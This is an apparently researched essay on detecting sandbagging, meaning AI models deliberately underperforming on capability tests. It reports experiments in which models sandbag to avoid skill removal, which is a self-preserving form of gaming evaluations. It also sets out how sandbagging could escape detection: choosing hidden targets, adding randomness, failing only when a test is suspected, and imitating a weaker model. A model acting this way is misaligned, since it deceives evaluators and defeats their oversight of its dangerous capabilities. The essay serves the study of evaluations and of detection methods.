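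An and colleagues did get a realistic range, from 44.1 to 85.2 percent, but only by having a separate program, instead of the language model, decide whether the simulated student would get each question right. The program decided at random, based on what that student was supposed to know, and the language model then wrote an explanation to fit.

There are exceptions. GPT-5.6 did much worse when told to answer as a beginner, and Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which frontier models adjusted their performance to roughly match that of weaker systems. However, lowering a score is easier than hitting a specific one.

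An incentive to score low can also reduce a model's score without bringing it close to the target. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Mistral Large received notes saying that its developers would erase its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 5 percent, followed by a single arithmetic question. Its performance fell 30 percent from its ordinary level, which would leave it far above 5 percent unless it was already very weak at arithmetic.

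These results suggest that a model following an instruction to underperform is unlikely to score close to a target. If it tries to score 40 percent, it may reveal itself by falling below the answer-key floor. Training can produce a precise score, but in Gan and colleagues' experiment the researchers controlled that score. They had the correct answers and chose the strength of the weights, so the model did not need to know the target. They also tried rewarding a model for scoring near a requested accuracy and leaving it to work out how, but three versions of this training moved the score by only one or two points.

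Gan and colleagues hit their targets less precisely on other tests. On tool use, even with the strength chosen specifically for those tasks, scores missed the target by an average of 7 points for the same model and 8 for a larger one. When they used the multiple-choice setting for a 60 percent target on two public benchmarks, the model scored 11 and 17 points too high. A developer who wanted a score just under a risk threshold would therefore probably need questions very similar to those on the actual test.

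### How much scores should vary

Suppose an evaluator draws batches of 100 questions at random from a large pool, and a model can answer half of the pool correctly. Its scores will vary because some batches happen to contain more questions that it can answer. The standard deviation of the number right is

√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5

where n is the number of questions in a batch and p is the model's accuracy on the pool. Scores of 45 or 55 are therefore ordinary. The chance of getting 49, 50 or 51 right on one batch is about 24 percent. If ten batches all fell in that range, the result would be far too regular, since luck would produce it only about once in 2 million attempts.

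An evaluator can test less extreme cases by comparing the observed variation with what luck predicts:

D = Σ (x_j − x̄)² / [n × p̂ × (1 − p̂)]

Here x_j is the number of correct answers in batch j, x̄ is the average over all batches, and p̂ is that average divided by n. With ten batches, D should be about 9, one less than the number of batches. If the scores average 50 but have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 5, D is only 1.44. A value that low would occur by chance about once in 400 attempts.

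The calculation works only if the evaluator assigns questions to batches at random, but test designers often prefer to give every batch the same mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose each batch has 50 easy questions, which an honest model gets right 95 percent of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it gets right 5 percent of the time. The model still averages 50, but its standard deviation is √(100 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 2.2. Ten such batches would typically give a D of about 1.7. Under the formula, that would be roughly a 1-in-200 coincidence, even though the model is honest.

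A model that reliably knows half of the answers and misses the rest will score close to 50% every time it is given the same questions. If its software always picks the most probable answer, it may get exactly the same score on every run. Little variation between repeated runs is therefore normal, so an evaluator checking whether scores are suspiciously regular needs new questions for each batch.

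Repeated runs can also reveal the opposite problem, too much variation. Suppose a model knows 90 of 100 answers and lowers its score to about 50 by failing each known question with a probability of 4/9. Its scores will have a standard deviation of about 4.7, compared with 2.2 for the honest model above. But a higher randomness setting also makes an honest model's scores vary more, so both models should be run at the same settings.

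### Why most sandbagging would look normal

On new questions, the same sandbagging model shows no unusual variation. Let k be the share of answers it knows and f the probability that it deliberately fails a question it knows. If it sees each question in a fresh conversation and decides independently, its chance of being right on a randomly drawn question is

p = k × (1 − f)

With k = 0.9 and f = 4/9, p is 0.5. The number of correct answers in a batch then has a standard deviation of √(n × p × (1 − p)), the same as for an honest model with an accuracy of p. For n = 100, this is again 5.

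The model's scores can vary by the usual amount even if it makes no random decisions. For example, it could fail all the questions on certain topics, and randomly drawn batches would contain different numbers of those questions.

For scores to vary less than luck predicts, the answers have to depend on one another. If every pair of answers in a batch has the same correlation, ρ, the variance of the number right is

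n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

To reduce the standard deviation from 5 to 1 in a batch of 100, ρ has to be about −0.0097, so each right answer has to make the others slightly less likely to be right. A model can arrange this if it remembers how it answered earlier questions. Separate copies of the model would need some way to coordinate, such as shared notes or a developer who decided in advance which questions they should miss.

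Yang and Zhang's experiment shows how memory of earlier answers can affect later ones. When they asked for two digits in one reply, the second tended to compensate for the first. When they asked for ten, with "1" supposed to appear 15 percent of the time, the average came much closer to the target, but the number of 1s varied too little between replies. True randomness would give exactly one "1" in about 35 percent of replies and three or more in about 18 percent. Most of the five models gave exactly one far too often, but Qwen 3 gave none in 98.8 percent of its replies.

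This suggests that evaluators looking for excess regularity should put many questions into one conversation, where a model with a target score could keep count. However, Yang and Zhang openly asked models for random digits, and the models had no knowledge to hide, so the experiment does not show how much a sandbagging model's scores would vary. Honest models may also let one answer influence the next, for instance by avoiding a letter they have just used, so evaluators should test some honest models in the same format.

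### A false alarm at 49.9 percent

In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, an honest model named Baobab scored 49.9 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The auditors used an automated agent to compare Baobab's answers with those of the weak reference model, which had scored about 30 percent. The agent reported "strong evidence of sandbagging". It pointed out that Baobab's score was almost exactly 50 percent and suggested that the model had aimed for that score to look neither too weak nor too strong.

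The score was only part of the evidence. The agent also objected to nonsensical arithmetic in Baobab's answers, and the auditors had evidence from other methods. The auditors estimated a 90 percent probability that Baobab was sandbagging on this test and did not lower it after they had a chance to train the model.

A score of exactly 50 percent is very weak evidence of sandbagging. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and a sandbagging model aims for 50 percent by deciding independently on each question whether to fail it. Its score will have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so it will get exactly 100 questions right only 5.6 percent of the time. Now suppose that honest models' abilities are spread evenly between 30 and 70 percent. About 1.2 percent of them will get exactly 100 right. That score is therefore about 4.5 times as likely from the sandbagging model as from an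 honest one, but this ratio applies only if the evaluator had a reason to suspect a target of 50 percent before seeing the score.

An analyst who noticed a score of 50 percent only after seeing the results would probably have been just as struck by 30, 40, 60 or 70. About 5 percent of honest models would land exactly on one of those five scores, compared with about 6 percent of sandbagging models that aimed for one of them. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2, which is almost no evidence. If the sandbagging models kept count and always hit their targets, the ratio would be about 20, which is much stronger evidence.

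Running many tests makes such coincidences common. The final round of the auditing game required predictions for 21 combinations of model and test. The table shows how often at least one of 21 honest scores would look suspicious if each score were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

| What the analyst finds suspicious | Chance for one score | Chance of at least one in 21 |
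|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 points of 50 | 0.2% | 4% |
| Within 0.1 points of a multiple of 10 | 2% | 35% |
| Within 0.1 points of a multiple of 5 | 4% | 58% |
| Within 1 point of a multiple of 10 | 20% | 99% |

On a test with 20 questions, every possible score is a multiple of 5 percent, so round numbers are common. A model that guesses on four-option questions will also tend to score near 25 percent without aiming for it.

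### Scores just under a risk threshold

A published threshold is a more plausible target than a round number, because crossing it can have consequences. A model could learn about such a threshold from its training data. Developers report results near thresholds in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. The table gives examples from Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and for the earlier Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

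| Model | Test | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | AI research tasks | 0.604 | 0.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | Building a compiler, complex cases | 69.4% | 90% |
| Opus 4 | Helping people plan to acquire a bioweapon | 2.53 times the score without help | 2.8 times |
| Sonnet 4 | Helping people plan to acquire a bioweapon | 1.70 times | 2.8 times |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Bioweapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 each | 27 of 33 |
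| Opus 4 | First of two long virology tasks | 0.83 | 0.5 (lower), 0.8 (upper) |
| Sonnet 4 | First of two long virology tasks | 0.55 | 0.5 (lower), 0.8 (upper) |

Only Opus 4's result in the bioweapon planning trial was just below a threshold. A model would have had trouble aiming for that result, because human participants wrote the plans with its help and outside experts graded them. Each group had only eight to ten people, and the scores varied so much that the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

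Anthropic also considered that score too close to the threshold to rule out the need for stricter safeguards, so a model trying to avoid those safeguards would have done better with a much lower score. In the AI research tasks, Opus 4.5 came even closer to a threshold but scored above it, where Anthropic's rules called for closer scrutiny.

These results are too few to show whether models' scores bunch below thresholds. They come from one developer and use different scales, and some involve the same models. A proper study would collect many scores and compare the number just below a threshold with the number just above. Within a narrow range around the threshold, honest scores should fall on the two sides about equally often. If ten independent, honest scores fell within a few points of their thresholds, the chance of at least nine being below would be about 1 percent.

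Even a real excess of scores just below a threshold would not show that the models had aimed for them. Developers may set thresholds slightly above what their current models can do, in which case many models will score just below the threshold while trying their best. A developer may also keep improving the prompts when a model does surprisingly badly but stop once the score looks acceptable, just short of a threshold. The score would then reflect poor elicitation, or sandbagging by the developer if it stopped in order to keep the score low.

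Scores can also bunch because a test has faulty questions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the best scores on this programming test rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI examined a set of problems that models often failed, making up 27.6 percent of the test, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16 percent of the whole test, so honest models would tend to stall at or below about 84 percent. If a developer had set a risk threshold at 85 percent, the models' scores would have bunched just under it without any model holding back.

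### Hiding the target

A model that can control its score can easily remove these patterns. It can aim for 47 percent instead of 50, or choose a slightly different target for each batch. To stay below a threshold, it only has to aim low enough that chance rarely pushes its score over. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent on a test of 200 questions. A model that aimed for 52 percent and failed questions independently would exceed the threshold only about once in 100 tests. It would look somewhat weaker than a model that tracked its score and stopped at 59 percent, but that is hardly a disadvantage if the goal is to seem harmless.

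A model that sees each question separately may have more trouble producing the right amount of randomness, given how badly models did at choosing digits. But Yang and Zhang mention, without giving the data, that models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 matched the requested probabilities when asked to use code. If a developer has trained a model to underperform, the model doesn't need to make random choices. It can miss the same questions every time, and its scores will still vary normally if the evaluator draws new questions at random.

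## Does a sandbagging model do worse when the setting looks like a test?

A model that controls its score well may show no sign of sandbagging within a single test. But it usually has no reason to fail when nobody is measuring it, so it may do better when the same questions look like ordinary work. To do this, it must be able to tell the two settings apart, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They also use the term for a model's stated belief that someone is testing it.

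Recognizing a test matters for sandbagging only if it makes the model do worse. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and even if it does mention it, its answers may not change. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use as separate from its tendency to think about the difference and act on it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also analyzes ability and tendency separately.

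OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly distinguishes metagaming from oversight gaming. In its terms, a model is metagaming when it reasons in writing about how others will grade or monitor it. It is oversight gaming when it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean.

### How well models recognize a test

Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. They asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure the model's performance.

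The answers were scored with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones tested.

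The result depends on which question researchers ask. When they asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind certain programming and office tasks, it classified at most 5 percent of its answers as pointing to a test. When they asked about the origin of the same records, the figure was over 89 percent. Li and colleagues also assume that models answer honestly, which nobody has checked, and a model could sandbag on this test too to hide its awareness.

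Other measurements count how often models bring up the possibility of a test themselves. OpenAI reports the following rates, based on the models' written reasoning:

| Model | Setting | Runs that mention a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high reasoning effort | The same tests | 41.1% |
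| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | The same tests | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| Several models | The original coding work | 0.76% |

For the simulated work, OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new models continue it with simulated tools. When another model had to pick out the real session from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

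These rates probably understate how often models recognize a test. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models without a separate reasoning stage mentioned being in a test less than 1 percent of the time, though their silence did not clearly show that they were unaware of it. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of audit transcripts, according to evidence from inside the model. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, points out that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did, so its true rate of awareness may be higher than the one OpenAI measured.

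None of these figures shows that a model did worse because it noticed a test. To find that out, an evaluator has to compare the model's performance in settings that look like a test and settings that don't.

### The same questions in two settings

An evaluator can give a model the same questions twice, once in a setting that looks like a test and once in one that looks like deployment, meaning ordinary use after release. Using the same questions ensures that the two sets don't differ in difficulty. The model should see each version in a fresh conversation, and whoever grades the answers should not know which setting they came from.

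Suppose a model answers 200 questions in both settings, with these results:

| | Solved in the test setting | Missed in the test setting |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in the deployment setting | 120 | 30 |
| Missed in the deployment setting | 10 | 40 |

The model scores 75 percent in the deployment setting and 65 percent in the test setting. The 160 questions with the same result both times say nothing about which setting is better for the model. The evidence is in the other 40. If the setting made no difference, a question that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

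(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

If the setting had no effect, a value of at least 10 would occur about 0.2 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.002). An exact calculation that treats the 40 questions as coin flips gives almost the same p-value. Comparing 75 percent with 65 percent as though they came from separate sets of questions would give a p-value of about 0.03, so the pairing makes the evidence much stronger.

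A model that answers with some randomness will change a few answers even if the setting stays the same. Those changes should favor each setting about equally, so they make a real difference in scores between settings harder to find but don't create a false one.

Detecting a small difference takes many questions. If a model's results differ between the two settings on a fifth of the questions, but its score is only 3 percentage points lower in the test setting, the evaluator would need about 1,700 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A test of a rare dangerous skill may have far fewer questions.

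### What else changes with the setting

McNemar's test can show that the setting changed the score, but not why. A question that looks like ordinary work usually comes with a reason for asking, and often with background material and earlier messages. A test question may require a single letter with no explanation. An honest model could easily do better on the work question because it has more context or more room to work out the answer.

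A model can also do worse when the setting looks like deployment. Models see many exam-style questions in training, so the familiar format may help them on tests. They may also refuse a dangerous request from an apparent user but answer it in an obvious exam. Either effect would lower the deployment score relative to the test score, which could hide sandbagging on the test.

Honest models' scores shift with a prompt's wording, even when the change seems unimportant. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, some prompts raised their scores. An evaluator therefore needs several versions of each setting and several honest models for comparison. If the suspect model loses 10 points in the test setting, wording is a poor explanation when similar honest models lose 0 to 4 points, but the drop is almost no evidence of sandbagging when they lose 8 to 12.

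Evaluators can also ask harmless questions in the same two settings. If a model loses 10 points on hazardous biology and none on ordinary biology, it is probably not just reacting to the format. They can instead keep the test-like appearance and change only what the model believes will happen if it does well, as two experiments from 2026 did.

### Raising the stakes of a high score

Chaudhary (2026) had models work in a simulated file system in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*. One file contained the questions, and another described the evaluation. In the control condition, models read in the description that developers would remove the tested skill if the score was low. In the second condition, they read a plain handwritten warning that developers would remove the skill if the score was high. In the third, another language model repeatedly rewrote that warning to make it more alarming,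 using the tested model's scores as feedback.

The final comparison used 600 questions per condition, or 164 for coding. The plain warning had little effect, lowering scores by at most 4.4 points. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the control condition and with the rewritten warning.

| Task | Claude-3.5-Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 99.8 → 26.5 | 97.8 → 4.0 | 98.2 → 8.3 |
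| Mathematical word problems | 94.7 → 17.5 | 93.2 → 39.8 | 96.0 → 23.2 |
| Science and technology knowledge | 80.3 → 57.3 | 81.8 → 68.2 | 73.5 → 33.3 |
| Coding | 87.2 → 86.6 | 82.9 → 54.9 | 86.6 → 0.0 |

In all three conditions, the models were told they were being evaluated. Since the control condition and the plain warning gave similar scores, neither a test-like setting nor a simple threat was enough to make these models fail. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of stakes than about the effect of recognizing a test. An evaluator could also have noticed some of these results without a second setting for comparison, because two of the arithmetic scores are far below chance.

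Chaudhary then looked at the reasoning of two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama, and counted how often a model said it would underperform but still gave the right answer. Among the questions the models had answered correctly in the control condition, this happened on roughly 4 to 8 percent of the arithmetic questions, 24 to 42 percent of the word problems and 42 to 78 percent of the knowledge questions.

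GPT-4o-mini stated a plan to fail all 136 coding problems it had previously solved, yet 86 of its programs still worked. In one case, it planned to cut the last character off the output but submitted a correct program. Llama, by contrast, broke every program it stated it would break. A stated plan to underperform therefore doesn't prove that the score is too low, and the evaluator still has to check the answers.

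Chaudhary suggests that a model sandbags more easily when it is simple to replace a known right answer with a wrong one. On an arithmetic question, it only has to choose another letter. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation, but Llama scored zero on coding, so requiring a working program does not always prevent sandbagging.

It is less clear why the models failed. Chaudhary argues that they were trying to preserve themselves instead of following orders, and cites the plain warning's small effect as part of the evidence. But at least one rewritten warning also directly ordered the model to keep its accuracy low, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the order.

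Chaudhary also took 2,419 wrong answers and replaced the reasoning behind them with the same model's reasoning from the control condition. In 99.3 percent of cases, the original reasoning showed signs of sandbagging and the replacement restored the right answer. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the replacement reasoning had already led to the right answer once and often stated it.

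According to the paper's abstract, sandbagging also occurred when the reasoning showed no awareness, but the detailed results contain only a few such cases. Sandbagging may be harder to detect in newer models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can, when told to underperform, do so in ways that evade monitors designed to catch sandbagging.

### Making a model believe the test matters

A warning in a prompt works only if the model believes it. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs by training them on fictional documents that presented a claim as true. They mostly used this method to study models that behave well only while someone is watching. After learning from the documents that monitoring was off, these models misbehaved more often when a prompt said the same.

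For sandbagging, the researchers taught the model the opposite: that the test had real consequences. They used Kimi K2.6, a large open model, and 135 harmless data-analysis tasks. In one condition, the model saw only the task. In the other, it also saw a note that the task was part of a test of dangerous capabilities and that another right answer would lead developers to remove some of its skills.

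In both conditions, the researchers used the system prompt to give the model the goal of helping as many users as possible and to tell it to secretly underperform on dangerous-capability tests, since a high score would interfere with that goal. The training documents made the note more believable.

A task counted as sandbagged only if the answer was wrong and another language model read the reasoning and judged the mistake deliberate. When testing a model with the note, the researchers used only tasks that the same model had solved without it. The model would still get some of those wrong by chance on a second attempt, so they needed the judgment about intent.

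Kimi sandbagged on 43 percent of the tasks with the note before the training and on 96 percent afterwards. It never sandbagged without the note, before or after. The training doesn't seem to have damaged its skill, because it solved at least 110 of 132 plain tasks before and at least 116 afterwards. When the researchers tried six other versions of the scenario and the note, the rate rose from 47 to 86 percent, so the effect did not depend on the exact wording in the documents.

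The model's reasoning shows that most of the change came from Kimi believing the note more often. Before the training, Kimi accepted the note as genuine in about 42 percent of runs and sandbagged in nearly all of those. It doubted the note in half of the runs and sandbagged in only about 6 percent of those. After the training, it accepted the note in 96 percent of runs. When it believed the note, it was about as willing to underperform as before.

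Comparing a model's scores in a test setting and a deployment setting can miss sandbagging. A model that is ready to sandbag may score the same in both because it doesn't believe the test has consequences, or because it suspects that the deployment setting is another test. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence of honesty, unless the evaluator has reason to think the model believed both settings were what they appeared to be.

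An evaluator who can train a suspect model could use the same method, teaching it that high scores will have consequences and checking whether its scores fall. A fall would show that the model will sandbag in some circumstances, but not that it did so on an earlier test. The training could also make a model more likely to underperform. Haroen and colleagues checked for this kind of side effect in a separate experiment on honesty. A model without the hidden tendency to misbehave did not start misbehaving after the training, and training on documents about an unrelated subject had little effect on a model with the tendency. They did not report the same checks for sandbagging.

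The experiment also can't show how often models have such a tendency on their own. Haroen and colleagues first looked for models that would hide misbehavior from observers without being told to. None of the 13 open models they tried did, so they told the models what goal to pursue.

### When underperforming is the best strategy

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) approach the question mathematically in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*. They imagine an agent that prefers dangerous actions and ask how it should behave if evaluators will shut it down for taking too many of them. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. In a survival bandit, the game also ends if the agent's running total crosses a limit.

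The test has T rounds. In each one, the agent chooses an action and receives a score for how dangerous the result is, which is also its reward. If its total reaches the threshold h*, the evaluators shut it down, and it loses everything it has collected. If it stays below the threshold, they release it, and it can act freely for another T′ rounds. It will then always choose its favorite action, which has an average reward of μ₁. During the test, the value of its position is therefore

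expected reward in the rest of the test + probability of survival × T′ × μ₁

The second term makes underperforming worthwhile. In one of the paper's examples, the test has 50 rounds, the threshold is 200, and the agent gets 100 free rounds if it survives. Its favorite action earns 78.4 on average and its weakest earns 2.4. Always choosing its favorite during the test would usually take it over the threshold within three or four rounds and leave it with nothing. If it chose its weakest action instead, it would survive about four times in five and could then expect 7,840 from the free rounds, so its expected total would be more than 6,000.

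Dyer and colleagues also prove when the agent will choose the action that gives it the best chance of survival. Let h be its total so far. Let β be the smallest amount by which the safest action raises the probability of survival compared with any other action, and let ε be the most reward during the test that it could gain by choosing differently. Once h is close enough to the threshold, the agent will choose the safest action if

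β × (h + T′μ₁) ≥ ε

The left side is the value of the extra chance of survival. In the example, with a total of 100, raising the probability of survival by 5 percentage points is worth 0.05 × 7,940, or 397. The largest possible score in any one round is 90, so the agent will give up a lot of reward during the test to improve its chances slightly.

The best strategy is usually to wait before failing. When the threshold was 1,000, the simulated agent chose its favorite action for about 5 to 10 rounds and then mixed in weaker ones. With a threshold of 200, it used the weakest action sooner and more often. A scorer would see dangerous results early and mostly harmless ones later.

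An honestly incapable agent should not show that change. Dyer and colleagues represent it as an agent that always takes the weakest action, and they compare the two explanations with a likelihood-ratio test:

1. Work out the best strategy for a sandbagging agent at every possible running total.
2. Multiply the probabilities of the observed scores under that strategy to get f₀.
3. Do the same for the honestly incapable agent to get f₁.
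4. Reject sandbagging if f₁/f₀ is above a chosen limit.

In this test, the evaluator assumes the agent is sandbagging and looks for evidence of incompetence, which is the reverse of the usual approach. Suppose the first score is 90, which the agent's favorite action produces 75 percent of the time and its weakest action 1 percent of the time. If a sandbagging agent would have started with the favorite action and an incompetent agent with the weakest, the sandbagging agent is 75 times as likely to get that score. A later score of 0 doesn't help distinguish them if both would have chosen the weakest action in that round.

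This explains why the test works well only with lenient thresholds. In simulations with 10,000 runs for each kind of agent, the test separated the kinds almost perfectly at a threshold of 500. At a threshold of 100, when the agent could expect 100 free rounds, the test was almost useless because the agent's best strategy was so close to constant failure. Dyer and colleagues conclude that evaluators should try to keep the agent from knowing how strict the test is or how much freedom it could have afterwards.

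The assumptions are strong. The agent must know the threshold, the length of the test, its running total and how risky each action is, and it must be able to work out the best strategy. The evaluator must know what the agent believes about all this. Real incompetence must look like the weakest action, but a weak language model might improve during a test or succeed on certain topics. A model that sees each question in a separate conversation would not know its running total.

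The early high scores also depend on the agent valuing the dangerous actions during the test. A language model that places no value on answering a biology question correctly could fail from the first question, and the test would have nothing to detect. Dyer and colleagues studied only simulated agents, and they acknowledge that an advanced agent might learn about the test and disguise its scores.

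### A model that behaves the same everywhere

A model that underperforms in every setting will show no difference between a test and ordinary use, and it doesn't have to recognize tests. In the survival bandit, however, it would lose nearly all the reward it was trying to protect. An agent that kept choosing its weakest action after release would earn about 240 over 100 rounds instead of 7,840.

A model that tried to fail only during tests would mistake some ordinary conversations for tests. Suppose that it can tell tests from ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.89, the best result Li and colleagues found, and that its suspicion scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both settings. To catch 90 percent of tests, it would also have to treat about a third of ordinary conversations as tests. Users would then see many of the same failures, and the difference in performance between the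 settings would shrink.

How much of a drawback this is depends on the goal of the model or its developer. If a model's only goal is to avoid retraining, being less useful may be an acceptable tradeoff. A developer with a password-locked model loses little, because the password still unlocks the skill.

A model that failed only on dangerous requests, but did so in every setting, would also lose little by underperforming. The paired comparison would show no difference between settings, although the gap between the model's scores on dangerous and harmless skills might still be suspiciously large.

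## What signs remain when a model imitates a weaker one?

A sandbagging model that behaves the same everywhere can still fail in ways that no honest model would, unless it answers as a real weaker model does. On multiple-choice tests, a weaker model usually scores about as well as guessing or better, spreads its answers across the options, and misses more hard questions than easy ones. It does poorly on dangerous and harmless subjects alike, and its scores vary by the usual amount whether or not the setting looks like a test. A model that imitated the weaker model's answers would reproduce all these patterns without needing to know which signs evaluators look for.

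### The most that a test of answers can achieve

Suppose an evaluator keeps a record of everything a model writes during a test. Any method of judging the model from its answers, however complicated, is a rule for choosing which records to flag.

For a sandbagging model and the honest weak model it imitates, the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate can't exceed the total variation distance between the two models' outputs. This distance is the biggest difference anyone could get by choosing which records to flag, even knowing exactly how often each model produces each record. As a formula:

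detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P(x) is the probability that the sandbagging model produces record x, and Q(x) is the same probability for the honest model. The distance is 0 if P(x) and Q(x) are equal for every record, and 1 if no record could come from both models.

If the distance between the imitator's records and the weaker model's is 0, every test flags both models at the same rate. A test that caught 90 percent of imitators would also flag 90 percent of the honest models they imitate, so a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Combining several signs doesn't help, because the combination is itself a test.

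A model is unlikely to imitate a weaker one perfectly, and small differences add up over many answers. Suppose 25 percent of an honest weak model's wrong answers are option D, compared with 30 percent of its imitator's, and each answer is independent of the others. If the evaluator sees only one wrong answer, the best rule is to flag the model when that answer is D. This rule flags 30 percent of imitators and 25 percent of honest models, a difference of 5 percentage points.

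With 100 wrong answers, the best rule is to flag a model that chose D at least 28 times. It would catch about 70 percent of imitators and wrongly flag about 28 percent of honest models. With 1,000 wrong answers, a similar rule would catch about 96 percent and wrongly flag about 4 percent.

To detect the imitation well, an evaluator has to know exactly how the honest model behaves. In practice, evaluators don't know which weak model a suspected model would resemble if it were honest, and honest models can easily differ from one another by more than 5 points.

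### The rules of the auditing game

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran an auditing game that shows how auditors cope with imitation in practice. A red team of three or four people built five models. A blue team of auditors, the same size, had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. A referee enforced the rules and judged the evidence.

The red team chose five tests:

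- reasoning puzzles from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard
- a programming test, BigCodeBench
- the science questions of GPQA Diamond
- tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent
- a hacking exercise, Intercode CTF, in which a model searches a computer system for a hidden piece of text

The red team favored difficult tests because it expected mistakes on them to look more plausible.

The red team made both sandbaggers by training the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one. One, Cedar, underperformed broadly, which the red team hoped would leave no odd gaps between its test scores. The other, Oak, underperformed only on the hacking exercise, which gave the auditors fewer places to catch it.

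The other three models were honest, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab used too many double negatives and repeated the answer options before choosing one. Oak had the same habits, so those habits could not be used to tell the two apart. Maple occasionally switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a small model padded to look large.

The auditors could read every transcript, rewrite any prompt and inspect the models' internal workings. Their reference model was the same 8-billion-parameter Llama that the sandbagging models imitated. They were not allowed to compare the tested models with one another or try to identify the public models behind them, because a real auditor often has only one unfamiliar model to examine.

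The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase. In the second phase, they had another 80 and could also train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations. Nobody told them their first-phase results before the second phase began.

To win, they had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging, and each honest model at most 50 percent. The referee also had to rate the evidence for every correct accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

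The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the auditors assigned to each model.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on the hacking exercise | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one of five models in the first phase and two of five in the second. They would have been right about three if they had called every model honest. After the first phase, they were confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

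The auditors' one early success was partly luck, because they were more suspicious of Oak on the reasoning puzzles, where it was not sandbagging, than on the hacking exercise, where it was. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities, since the rules rewarded confidence. Even so, the first-phase ranking was wrong, because the auditors rated all three honest models as far more suspicious than Cedar.

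### Why reading the answers failed

Reading transcripts had worked better in an easier trial game, with five different models and a limit of 40 person-hours. One sandbagger in that game, Tarun, had learned to underperform from the answers of a model told to write flawed code. Some of Tarun's programs had mistakes that looked obviously deliberate, such as dropping the last row of a table or rounding to one decimal place instead of the required two. The auditors put the probability that Tarun was sandbagging at 91 percent.

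The other sandbagger in the trial, Beren, was trained on real mistakes made by weaker models, and the auditors never put the probability that it was sandbagging above 49 percent. Beren still made some odd errors, such as claiming that ice is a mixture of gases.

Cedar's imitation was better than Beren's. The auditors searched its transcripts by hand and with automated tools and found nothing suspicious. On one puzzle, a model had to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones and four chairs. With its password, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar said it would ignore the chairs, but then counted the trombones as one instrument and the chairs as another, for a total of 8. The 8-billion-parameter Llama also counted the trombones as one instrument, and answered 6. The red team had not trained Cedar on these puzzles, so it had learned to give wrong answers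 on tasks outside its training.

The copy was far from exact, however. The table compares Cedar's scores with those of the model it imitated.

| Test | Cedar | Cedar with password | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 75% | 90% | 61% |
| Programming | 44% | 48% | 39% |
| Hacking exercise | 31% | 58% | 21% |
| Science questions | 37% | 45% | 30% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 97% |

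With differences this large, a test could easily tell Cedar's answers from the reference model's. That would not have helped the auditors, because an honest model can also be better than the reference at reasoning and worse at tic-tac-toe. Maple, for example, scored 91 percent on the reasoning puzzles and 5 percent at tic-tac-toe. A sandbagger therefore only has to resemble some model that could plausibly exist, rather than a particular weak one, and the auditors had only one honest model to judge plausibility by.

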